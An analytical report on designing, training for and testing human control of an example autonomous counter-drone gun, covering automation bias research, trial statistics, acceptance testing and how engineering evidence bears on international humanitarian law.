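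The threshold for raising an alert involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the system usually flags 40 hostile drones and 10 harmless objects a week, and a lower threshold would add one more drone and 40 more harmless objects. At 35 seconds each, the extra checks would take only about 24 minutes a week. The bigger problem is that the share of genuine alerts would fall from 80% to 45%, and operators who keep finding birds may start to dismiss alerts. One solution is to use two thresholds. Objects above the lower one appear on the map, but only those above the higher one trigger an alarm. The gun should never fire automatically at anything between the two.

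The operator also needs more than one way to intervene. A hold postpones the shot while the gun keeps tracking the object, so an unsure operator can use it without giving up the defence of the base. An abort stops an engagement that has begun. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, but nobody can recall the gun's rounds, so the gun's display should not use a word that implies otherwise. Each command should do the same thing in every mode. Stopping should take one key press, but an action that could start firing should take two, and the display should state the consequence before the second: "Ready: the gun will fire at one object now." This protects less if the message appears dozens of times a day and crews press twice out of habit.

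Handing a task back from the machine to a person is the hardest of these to design. Hawley notes that operators who have not been in direct control are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to act on it. If the gun's software hands over a confusing object with ten seconds left, the operator becomes responsible for the decision without a realistic chance to make it. The gun should hand over an object only if the operator still has the 60 seconds a check may need. Otherwise, it should follow a default the commander chose beforehand and tell the operator which one.

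### What experiments have found

Laboratory studies can vary one feature of an aid at a time, unlike accident reports. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it, although the instruments showed both groups the same information. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them.

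Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow bad automated advice. This casts doubt on the example gun's reliance on a crew commander to catch the operator's mistakes. The commander probably needs separate evidence, such as a report from air traffic control, and has to form an opinion before hearing the operator's.

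The order in which people see evidence and advice also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a programme that chooses its display by user preference could easily pick a less effective one. For the gun, this suggests showing the camera image for a few seconds before the label "hostile". The operator has time for that with 65 seconds, but probably not with 25.

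Researchers disagree about whether explanations improve decisions or merely make people trust the machine more:

- Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent. The agent's top plan was wrong in three missions out of eight. When the display revealed more of the agent's reasoning, performance and trust both rose, without any increase in workload or response time.
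- Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used judgements about reviews and law school test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not make the human and AI together more accurate than showing the AI's confidence.
- Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made it much easier to check the answer than to solve the maze unaided.

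The third result may explain the other two. An explanation helps if it makes a mistake quicker to find. For the gun, a box drawn around the supposed rotors in the camera image does this, because the operator can see at once whether there are rotors. The operator could not check a sentence about the object's flight profile in the time available. Puscas similarly warns that dashboards which reveal part of an AI's reasoning add complexity and can compromise control. The vehicle study is closest to the gun's task, but its agent was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it. An operator whose software is wrong once in several hundred alerts has much less reason to check.

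The number of objects an operator must handle also limits how much a display can help. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The results also suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than 70% of the time. The gun's operator needs 35 of the available 65 seconds to check one drone, or 54% of the time. A second drone would raise this to 108%.

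*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a test of 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make the gun's operators more prone to automation bias if it only teaches them that the software is good. The participants were members of the public and their mistakes could not kill anyone, so the size of the effect may not carry over to soldiers.

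None of these experiments used the AI models of 2025 or 2026. A more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give people less practice at catching them. There is little reason to expect people to monitor a machine more carefully because it is rarely wrong.

### What training can and cannot repair

Operators can watch for a weakness only if somebody tells them about it. The Patriot crews believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although test reports indicated otherwise. The gun's two-week course should therefore include the classifier's known failures, with the actual images, and the team must revise the course whenever the supplier retrains the software. Puscas adds that weapons that keep learning in service will need new training curricula and methods.

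Telling people about automation bias helps only partly. In the crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues, such training reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but did not reduce how often they missed events the computer had not reported. Practice with failures works somewhat better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely.

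The gun's operators will not get this practice from ordinary shifts. Each of the four operators sees about 12 alerts a week. If the software misclassifies 1% of them, each operator sees about six errors a year. One afternoon in a simulator with ten misclassifications would show an operator more errors than a year and a half of shifts. Instructors should explain that the real error rate is much lower, or operators may return to duty and cancel shots at genuine drones.

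A simulator can't produce every situation that matters. Hawley considers extreme situations the hardest to train for, and these are when the operator has to step in. He also criticises training that rewards fast, correct drills. A crew can execute every drill perfectly and still be helpless when a balloon drifts over the fence during a raid. He proposes giving trainees difficult cases over a long period instead, so that they learn when to trust the system. Armies tend not to allow enough time for this, since they move people to other jobs soon after they become proficient.

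Skills also fade without use. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, in a briefing after the 2003 losses, the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The gun's crew could likewise lose the ability to recognise a helicopter if every exercise is a drone raid. A monthly test on harmless objects would reveal the decline, and the commander could restrict the gun to manual mode until the crew has practised again.

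Crews also need to practise with the people they depend on. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier that the cruiser was escorting, and narrowly missed another. The crew of the first aircraft survived. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, which means people speaking up and stepping in when a colleague is about to make a mistake. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The gun's crew and the local air traffic controllers should at least rehearse the call that closes the northern sector.

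Training cannot make people good at watching a quiet screen all night. General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley now thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supports a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, where approving each shot would overwhelm people. For the gun, his argument supports shorter watches and automatic modes that run only for the minutes of a raid. Airports keep X-ray screeners alert by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into the scans. The gun's display could do the same with harmless objects, provided that a separate lock prevents the gun from firing during the exercise.

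Training appeals to project managers as a remedy because it comes from someone else's budget and can happen later. Hawley found that Patriot's developers had often dismissed human performance problems as training issues, and that the training then mostly never happened. When the Army evaluated the new Patriot software after the war, it concluded that the demands on operators exceeded its training standard. American procedure usually required the programme manager to submit a plan for fixing hardware and software faults before release, but it required no such plan for training. A team that proposes training as the remedy for a bad display should have to specify the course, the hours and who will pay for them.

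## Testing whether operators can exercise control

A training course for the gun's crew is based on the prediction that operators will afterwards be able to stop a wrong shot. Inspecting the gun is not enough to test that prediction. Van Diggelen contrasts the problem with the ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can detect an illegal substance in a weapon, but control is much harder to detect because it is a relation between people, technology and context. A crew might have good control of the gun when rested and in open country, but very little when tired and beside a town. Testers therefore need real operators, realistic situations and enough trials to distinguish a reliable crew from a lucky one.

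### From walkthrough to service

Testing usually starts with cheap, artificial exercises and moves towards expensive, realistic ones:

| Stage | What testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Operators talk through a raid using a mock-up of the console | Steps they miss, and how well they predict the gun's next action |
| Simulation | Operators who have taken the standard course defend a simulated base | Response time, correct interventions, wrongly accepted recommendations, situation awareness, workload, predictions |
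| Live trial | Crews use the installed gun against target drones | Response time, correct interventions and workload, compared with the simulator's results |
| Acceptance | The ministry checks the production gun against its requirements | Response time, wrongly accepted recommendations and predictions, against thresholds fixed beforehand |
| Service | The in-service team studies logs and runs regular exercises | Changes in response time, cancellations and errors caught |

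Testers should report needless interventions along with correct ones. They should also examine the recommendations that operators wrongly accepted. An operator who never opened the camera image needs a different remedy from one who studied it and still mistook a helicopter for a drone, and testers can use the console's log to tell the two apart.

Testers can measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screen and asking operators where the nearest civil aircraft is. They can measure workload by asking operators to rate their effort and by timing their replies to radio calls. To measure how well operators can predict the gun's actions, testers ask them what it will do next.

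Flying a helicopter through the line of fire is too dangerous for a live trial. Testers can instead add a simulated helicopter to the display while the gun fires over an empty range, which tests the stop command but not the camera. They can then fly a real helicopter past an unloaded gun to test the camera. Testers can also use live trials to check the simulator. If crews take a median of three seconds to stop the simulated gun and four to stop the real one in the same situation, testers should distrust the simulator's other stopping times too.

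Boardman and McNeish want testers to check the written requirements and also assess whether the human role suits the full range of intended uses. The gun could meet its requirement to stop within four seconds and still be unsuitable for a site where warnings usually arrive two seconds before impact.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators must stop the gun in time in 95% of trials, and a test team records 20 successes out of 20. This result isn't enough to show that they meet the requirement, because operators who succeed only 90% of the time would produce it in about one in eight such tests.

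If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, which means that operators whose true rate is no better than 95% should have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. The number of trials is then

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

so they need 59 independent trials with no failures. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299. If testers plan to allow one failure, the 95% claim needs 93 trials.

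The 59-trial test would often reject a good gun. Operators who succeed 99% of the time would pass it without a failure in only about 55% of attempts. A plan with 181 trials that allows up to four failures gives the same protection against accepting a bad gun, and those operators would pass about 96% of the time. The ministry has to decide whether the lower risk of rejecting a good gun justifies running three times as many trials.

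These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they are not if the same people do several each. Somebody who is slow once will probably be slow again. Statisticians describe this with a within-operator correlation, which is 0 if a person's results are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Twelve operators who do five trials each produce 60 results, but with a correlation of 0.2 these count as only

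60 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 33

independent trials. Without any failures, 33 trials support a claim of about 91%, and the gun has not met its requirement.

Adding operators helps much more than adding trials per operator. Twenty-two operators would be enough with five trials each, but the original twelve would each need 236. The airfield's own eight crew members could not produce the equivalent of more than 40 independent trials, however many trials they ran, so the testers have to borrow operators from other units.

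The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If nobody fails, the pass-or-fail results don't show how much operators differ, so testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier trials or recorded response times. If the correlation were 0.5, the same 60 results would count as 20 trials and support only about 86%.

Test situations can also be too similar. If 59 operators all see the same balloon, testers learn little about how operators would respond to a different one.

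### Errors that testers have to plant

An operator can wrongly accept a recommendation only when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the gun's software makes one wrong recommendation in 200. Testers would need an average of 11,800 recommendations to see 59 wrong ones. At 50 alerts a week, collecting them would take about four and a half years.

Testers therefore plant errors. If they make one recommendation in ten wrong, they need only 590 recommendations. But operators then meet errors 20 times as often as in service, and may well start checking more carefully. A good result shows that operators can catch errors when they expect them, but the ministry also needs to know whether they catch errors that are as rare as those in service.

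Testers can reduce this problem by analysing each operator's first planted error separately, because nothing in the trial has yet made the operator suspicious. That error should ideally come after hours of correct recommendations. This method needs many operators, since each has only one first error. Testers can also vary the error rate. If operators catch 98% of errors when one recommendation in ten is wrong but only 92% when one in 50 is wrong, testers should expect a lower catch rate at one in 200.

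Tests are better when they use recorded mistakes by the actual classifier, provided that the operators haven't already seen them in training. An engineer who invents errors will tend to choose ones that are obvious to an engineer.

### Experiments that tried to measure control

A few researchers have tried to measure meaningful human control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO divided it into three parts. Subjective control is the control people feel they have. Normative control means the team's decisions follow guidelines from an outside authority, and moral control means they follow the person's own values.

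They tested their measures in February 2021 on 21 people without medical training, who played a doctor during a pandemic. Each participant dealt with four sets of 16 patients and had three intensive care beds and six ward beds to allocate. Participants worked alone first, then with a software agent in three arrangements: the agent gave advice, took some of the patients, or decided every case itself using values the participant had stated beforehand. The last arrangement is a simple form of prior control.

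Only normative control differed clearly between the arrangements. Decisions followed the guidelines most often when participant and agent divided the patients, and next most often when the agent gave advice. Compliance was lower when either decided alone, and those two cases did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly either, although a sample of 21 could easily miss a moderate difference. The moral measure failed because decisions were unrelated to the values participants had stated, which the researchers blame on their questionnaire. The paper's abstract still presents all three measures as a practical way to assess control.

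The normative measure also has problems. One experienced ambulance nurse judged each patient without considering how many beds were left. Saving a bed for a sicker patient could therefore count as a violation, even when it was good planning. Van den Bosch and colleagues also acknowledge that a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence, without anyone controlling it. If testers counted only good outcomes in the gun's trials, they could likewise miss a lack of human control.

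Van den Bosch and colleagues infer from their results that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. That seems too strong, because their participants instructed the agent by answering at most eight short questions about age, gender, marital status and profession. A commander who has spent a day rehearsing the gun's limits in a simulator would have much more influence over what it does.

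The group's experiments also raise a concern about responsibility. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) argue that humans should answer for violations because artificial agents have no legal position. Yet Van den Bosch and colleagues report that medical experts in an earlier study tended to dissociate themselves from the agent's decisions, despite instructions to stay critical.

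In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) relied less on people's feelings. They had 72 participants fight simulated fires with two software agents, one of which left 71% of the decisions to the participant and the other 19%. Participants could take decisions back from either agent. The researchers paused each task twice to test participants' awareness of the situation and understanding of the agent. They also logged whether participants intervened when they should have, and asked how much control and moral responsibility they felt. They scaled these five measures from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the score for control.

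Participants had higher control scores with the agent that left them more decisions. Their understanding of the agent was most often the lowest of the five measures, and only 53% noticed any difference between the agents. Explanations had no significant effect on the control score, although participants took back more decisions when the agent described the possible consequences.

Part of the difference between the agents came from how the researchers scored interventions. Participants made an error if they let an agent keep a decision above a certain level of moral sensitivity. The less autonomous agent never kept such decisions, so nobody could make this error with it. This probably explains only part of the result, since interventions were the lowest measure in just 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent. The level came from a survey of when people would feel uncomfortable leaving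 a decision to a machine. For the gun, the facts of the scenario and legal advice should determine which interventions count as correct.

People who feel more in control can even perform worse. In a study of partly automated driving, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers who reacted more slowly when the automation failed without warning tended to report more control. The researchers had expected the opposite. Complacency could explain this, but it doesn't fit another result. The study compared two driving modes, and drivers reacted faster in the one that gave them a stronger sense of control. A ministry should not treat operators' sense of control as grounds for accepting a gun.

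In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, a focus group of five experts similarly saw situation awareness and performance as objective measures of whether control traces back to a person.

### Adding up a score

A programme manager would probably prefer one number to six. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for cyber weapons. They rate from 0 to 1 how well a state understands the weapon (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The score is a weighted sum:

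control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The paper gives override the largest weight because legal and humanitarian sources emphasise the ability to stop a system. But it found no published study that measured the relative weights, and it calls its figure for override "a design choice". It describes a panel of experts that could supply better weights, but the panel has not been convened.

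The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that probability is 85%. If the gun had full marks for everything except time, where it had zero, it would score 0.90 and pass, even though its operator never had time to intervene. Nayak and colleagues give a similar example, in which a weapon passes with an override rating of 0.60 when it should have at least 0.93. They therefore also require each rating to be checked separately. That solves the problem, but the total score then has little effect on the decision.

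The ratings in Nayak and colleagues' study also depend on who assigns them. In their own ratings, eleven real cyber operations failed and one invented defensive system passed with 0.91. When three instances of a language model rated the same cases independently, they scored the invented system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. Nayak and colleagues accept that it is therefore an open question whether any usable system would pass.

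Verhagen and colleagues take the lowest measure, which prevents a good audit log from making up for a lack of time. Their method still treats equal scores on different measures as equal control. Someone who rates their control at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 scores 0.75, as does someone who answers three quarters of the awareness questions correctly, but there is little reason to think these represent the same amount of control. The gun's separate thresholds remain the better choice for acceptance.

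### Acceptance and independent testers

Before the first acceptance trial, the ministry should fix the number of trials, the pass mark and the rules for discarding a result. Otherwise the supplier can keep asking for another attempt. Operators with a true success rate of 95% have about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test in one attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three. A second attempt is reasonable if the supplier has fixed something, but results from before the fix should not count towards it.

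Someone independent of the supplier and the project team should review the test evidence, because the supplier wants to pass and the project team wants to finish. In the United States, the armed services have their own test agencies. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their trials for major programmes and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 people to 46 and its contractor support reduced.

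The law still requires major programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production. The order mainly reduced the number of people who can read a test plan closely and notice, for example, that it includes no wrong engagements for operators to stop. A programme that tests in late 2026 should therefore ask the office which plans it will review and which trials it will attend. A weapon as small as the example gun would probably depend on the service's own testers anyway.

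In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University suggest accepting systems more gradually. The navy currently certifies that equipment is safe to operate and, separately, that people operate it safely, much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. The researchers argue that neither check covers software that makes its own decisions, and they propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would get interim accreditation for a particular environment and full accreditation only after extensive use, and it could lose either at any time.

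The proposal comes from preliminary doctoral research and is not navy policy. In a useful early step, the team asks whether each part of the system needs to be autonomous, given the cost of assuring it. Most people interviewed at the ministry and in industry had confused automated systems with autonomous ones, so they may be requesting autonomy that some projects don't need.

Provisional approval also suits software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. But satisfactory service is weak evidence about rare events. If an aircraft enters the gun's danger area in one engagement out of 1,000, crews would need about 59,000 engagements to meet 59 such cases. The gun could be fully accredited long before then, without any crew ever having to stop it for an aircraft. The interim period should therefore include exercises with planted aircraft, and full accreditation should depend on both the results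 of these exercises and the service record.

### After an update or a move

Test results apply to the software, crews and surroundings that produced them. When one of these changes, testers need to work out which results still hold:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test again first |
|---|---|---|
| Software update to the display or controls | Operators find the right key and understand the messages | Stopping time, false confirmations |
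| Retrained classifier | Operators know when the software tends to be wrong | Wrongly accepted recommendations, predictions |
| New theatre | The camera, the time budget and the legal assumptions suit the site | Recognition of local aircraft and objects, time available, workload |

A more accurate classifier can still make the operator's job harder if it makes mistakes the operator does not expect. Suppose testers replay 10,000 recorded objects through the old and new software. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong, having corrected 70 of the old mistakes and added 30 new ones. Operators will not expect those 30, so the revised training course should cover them. Testers should also withhold some of the recordings from the supplier so that nobody can tune the software to pass.

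Repeating 110 trials with 22 operators after every monthly update would be impractical. A short test may be enough for most updates, but the team should compare each version with the last fully tested one. If it compares each version only with the previous one, twelve small changes can add up to a large change in how the gun behaves without ever triggering a full retest.

Replayed recordings are less useful in a new theatre because they come from the old one. A desert base may have clearer air, different helicopters and children flying kites. Until the team has new recordings and trials, the commander can use manual mode or a smaller sector. Boardman and McNeish consider feedback from operations particularly important after retraining or a move, and want crews to have a way to report any loss of control. A sudden drop in cancelled shots is also worth investigating. The classifier may have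 improved, or the operators may have stopped checking, and planting a few errors would help the team tell which.

### Several systems at once

The gun could pass all these tests and still become uncontrollable when it works with other equipment. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can lose control of a group of systems that operate together (a "system of systems") because interactions between them produce behaviour nobody anticipated.

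Suppose the base buys a second gun and links the two so that each covers gaps left by the other. A helicopter approaches, and the operator closes the first gun's northern sector. The first gun stops covering that sector, but the second detects the gap and extends its own sector to fill it. Both guns have met their specifications, yet the helicopter is still in danger. A jammer that protects the base from drones could also block the link that carries the stop command.

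Testing every combination of systems soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Five systems can form 26 groups of two or more, before counting their modes and software versions. The assurance model by Spayne and colleagues calls for a list of everything that may interact with an autonomous system, including people and unintended connections. Testers can use such a list to find systems that share an operator, a data link or airspace, and test those together first.

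Testers should also measure the operator's workload across all the equipment, since one person may be unable to handle two guns together even if each passed a workload test on its own. When the operator orders a stop, they should measure the time until the last weapon in the group stops firing into that area, whichever console sent the command.

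## How far engineering evidence answers the legal question

Suppose the example gun has passed all its tests, including those with a second gun beside it. On a Saturday morning the commander activates it, the gun shoots down a drone, and the wreckage injures a trader at the market. A military lawyer investigating the injury will want the test reports, because they show what the crew could see and how quickly they could have stopped the gun. But the lawyer has to decide whether this commander acted lawfully that morning, which the testers did not study.

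### A success rate and a single attack

Engineers measure how often something works across a range of conditions, while lawyers apply international humanitarian law (IHL) to a particular attack, and mostly to the decisions behind it. According to Trumbull, a legal scholar whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, IHL focuses on whether an operator's decisions are reasonable rather than on their effects.

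Suppose a commander checks the flight schedule, closes the northern sector and activates the gun, and an unannounced helicopter then flies in from the south. If the gun fires at it, testers would record a failure, but the commander may have acted lawfully. If a commander skipped the checks and no helicopter happened to appear, testers would record a success.

A gun can also meet a requirement on average but fall short in the conditions of the attack in question. Suppose operators recognise 97% of harmless objects in most conditions but only 80% when low sun washes out the display. If a tenth of the trials take place in low sun, the overall figure is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 80 = 95.3%. The gun would then meet its 95% requirement even though its operator would misjudge one harmless object in five during an attack at sunset.

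Autonomous weapons narrow this gap, though. A soldier with a rifle judges one target, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period of activation. This is close to what testers do, and a commander who ignores a known sunset figure will find the decision hard to defend. But the ICRC wants the user to ensure that all possible strikes will comply, and no test can show this. Even 299 trials without a failure support a claim of only 99% reliability. The duty covers only reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, which leaves some room for error, but IHL does not specify how much.

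Testers also compare the gun with its specification, whereas the rules on precautions may require a comparison with other weapons. The ICRC argues that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not satisfy these rules by itself. Using an autonomous weapon also does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the base also has a jammer that could bring the drone down in an empty field, firing the gun towards the market could be unlawful even if the gun meets its specification. Testers can help by running the same raids with the jammer and with the gun in each of its modes, so that the commander knows what harm to expect from each choice.

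### Proportionality without a number

A requirement needs a threshold, but states have never agreed how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage. Suppose firing trials suggest that shooting down a drone over the eastern fence on a Saturday would injure somebody once in 50 engagements. The commander might accept that risk to stop a drone carrying explosives towards a hangar full of people, but not to stop one photographing a runway it has already photographed repeatedly. Engineers can measure the expected harm, which is the same in both cases, but the military advantage depends on what the drone is about to do.

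Lawyers also disagree about which engagements to weigh together. The ICRC notes that some states, including Britain, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. It accepts this for strikes within one concerted operation with defined limits, such as several loitering weapons sent against the radars of a single air defence system. Otherwise, the commander must weigh each strike separately. By that reasoning, six drones in a coordinated raid might count together, but six unrelated drones arriving over a long activation would not. The gun's designers cannot settle this question, but they can make the software record whether the drones arrived as a group.

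Armed forces can still set their own numerical limits. A ministry could forbid automatic fire wherever the expected harm exceeds one injury in 1,000 engagements, and engineers could test the gun against that limit. American forces have at times used a similar limit, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", to decide which strikes needed higher-level approval. Such a limit helps to catch dangerous attacks, but it does not define "excessive", because harm below it may still be too much if the military advantage is trivial.

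States can also negotiate a technical threshold. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object. An inspector can count submunitions, but the negotiators chose the limit rather than deriving it from a measurement of proportionality. A ministry would likewise have to choose the threshold for the gun.

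### What human factors teams are asked to improve

Ministries mostly fund human factors work to get equipment that people can use effectively and safely. If nobody has made control over force a requirement, a team can therefore do excellent work without improving anyone's control.

Suppose a team compares two displays using 1,000 alerts, of which 980 are hostile drones and 20 are harmless objects. Crews using the first display shoot down 931 drones and spare 10 harmless objects, while crews using the second shoot down 882 and spare 19. A team that scores overall performance will recommend the first display because its crews make the right choice in 941 cases, compared with 901 for the second, even though they fire at ten harmless objects instead of one.

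Effectiveness and control overlap. The Patriot units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 then lost their authority to engage, so poor control also made them less useful. Human factors specialists also care about control. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes two of them, Boardman and Butcher of the British defence laboratory, calling for modes of operation that require human input at specific steps of targeting. The overlap is weakest for civilians, because the armed forces lose no aircraft when they wrongly shoot at a civilian drone. The gun therefore needs a separate threshold for harmless objects, and destroying more hostile drones cannot make up for failing to meet it.

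### Testing the operator and judging the commander

The stop test measures operators' performance, but the duty to weigh civilian harm falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. The commander who orders the attack may never have used the console.

Lena Trabucco, who described the hypothetical drone strike in which an operator's silence counted as permission, has since examined designers, commanders and operators in a three-part study. She summarises it in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security. In her account, operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, observe it, and terminate engagements that risk breaking the law. Automation bias, fatigue and the machine's speed make these tasks difficult. Designers have already chosen the training data and interface, and commanders have set the area, targets and duration. She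 concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

If she is right, most trials concentrate on the person with the least control. Commanders are hard to test because there are so few of them. To show that commanders predict the gun's behaviour correctly 90% of the time, testers would need 29 commanders to each make one correct prediction. The airfield has one commander, who will probably leave within a few years. Testers can borrow commanders from other bases, but they may still not have tested the one who signs the order.

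Operator trials bear directly on one legal duty, the duty to stop an attack when it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful, because the operator at the console is often the person who finds out. Trabucco's ranking also depends on the design. An operator who has a camera image and 65 seconds has much more control than one who has a request for permission and 15 seconds.

Trabucco does not expect commanders to read code, any more than they need to understand the physics of bullets. They do need to know when the weapon is likely to fail. They can learn this from a test report that gives the result for low sun separately, but a single overall figure of 95% is of little use to somebody planning an attack at sunset. Trabucco also wants states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Otherwise, if control is spread among many people, each could easily assume that somebody else had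 checked the market.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The public can't read the full official reports on the Patriot losses or the British ministry's toolkit for ethical risk assessment. Armed forces have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who learned that the gun's operator can check only one drone in 65 seconds would send four in that time. But a ministry can also exaggerate its results when nobody outside can check them.

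Wood (2026), who writes on military ethics, assumes that the states and companies developing autonomous weapons act in good faith, because no rule would matter to those who don't. This is reasonable for a philosophical argument, but it overlooks the common case of a ministry that fully intends to obey the law but needs the weapon soon, and so may interpret its own test results too favorably.

A legal reviewer with a security clearance can check unpublished results, and so can an independent test agency if it has enough staff. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose adding transparency duties and verification procedures to a treaty. Under their proposal, people select the targets by default, and a state might have to tell the other parties which weapons depart from this and why. Other governments would then know what kind of control the state claims to have, but not whether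 its operators can exercise it.

A ministry could go further and publish its test method without the scores. Outsiders would learn how many operators took part, what share of the recommendations was deliberately wrong, who chose the scenarios, and whether the supplier had retrained the software since. An enemy would not learn how many seconds the crew has to act. Without the scores, outsiders could not confirm a good result, but they could identify a test that included no wrong recommendations for operators to stop.

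### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers think that existing law and competent engineering already deal with the problem. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) points out that people write the control software and define its decision processes, an emphasis that differs from the ICRC's call for a treaty. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, finds that IHL specifies no particular degree of intervention, but concludes that people must at least be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear. Engineers can turn those obligations into design requirements. For example, the duty to cancel an attack leads to a stop command, and the duty to weigh civilian harm leads to a map of where debris would fall.

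Wood argues that limits set before activation can provide meaningful control without live supervision. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. If the owner forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, the owner still controls the thermostat and is responsible for the failure. Similarly, a commander who forgets the Saturday market may fully control the gun and still breach a duty. Engineers can provide strong evidence about whether the gun obeyed its limits, but much less about whether those limits were right.

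The ICRC disagrees that instructions given before an attack can be enough on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues while it is under way. It also notes that states derive different limits from the same rules. A contractor trying to comply with existing law may therefore have to build a live video link for one customer and only a timer for another.

Project teams can tailor human factors work until little remains, and they can waive requirements when money runs short. Part of the argument for a binding rule on control is that a project manager can't waive a treaty, although a government may interpret it loosely. GIGA, a German research institute, calls for binding prohibitions on unpredictable weapons and for technical standards on explainability and human control, and considers voluntary measures clearly insufficient. Amoroso and Tamburrini would divide a treaty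 into parts on training, control by design and control in use. A technical annex would specify which explanations the weapon must provide to its operators.

The history of landmines only partly supports this position. States restricted mines in a 1980 protocol and strengthened it in 1996 with fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. In 1997, most states decided that these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned them. The ICRC draws on this experience to recommend a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The history also shows that putting a technical safeguard in a treaty does not make it adequate.

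The two camps agree more than they seem to, because the ICRC believes that a rigorous legal review under existing law should already impose many of the limits it wants in a treaty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether states will conduct such reviews without being made to.

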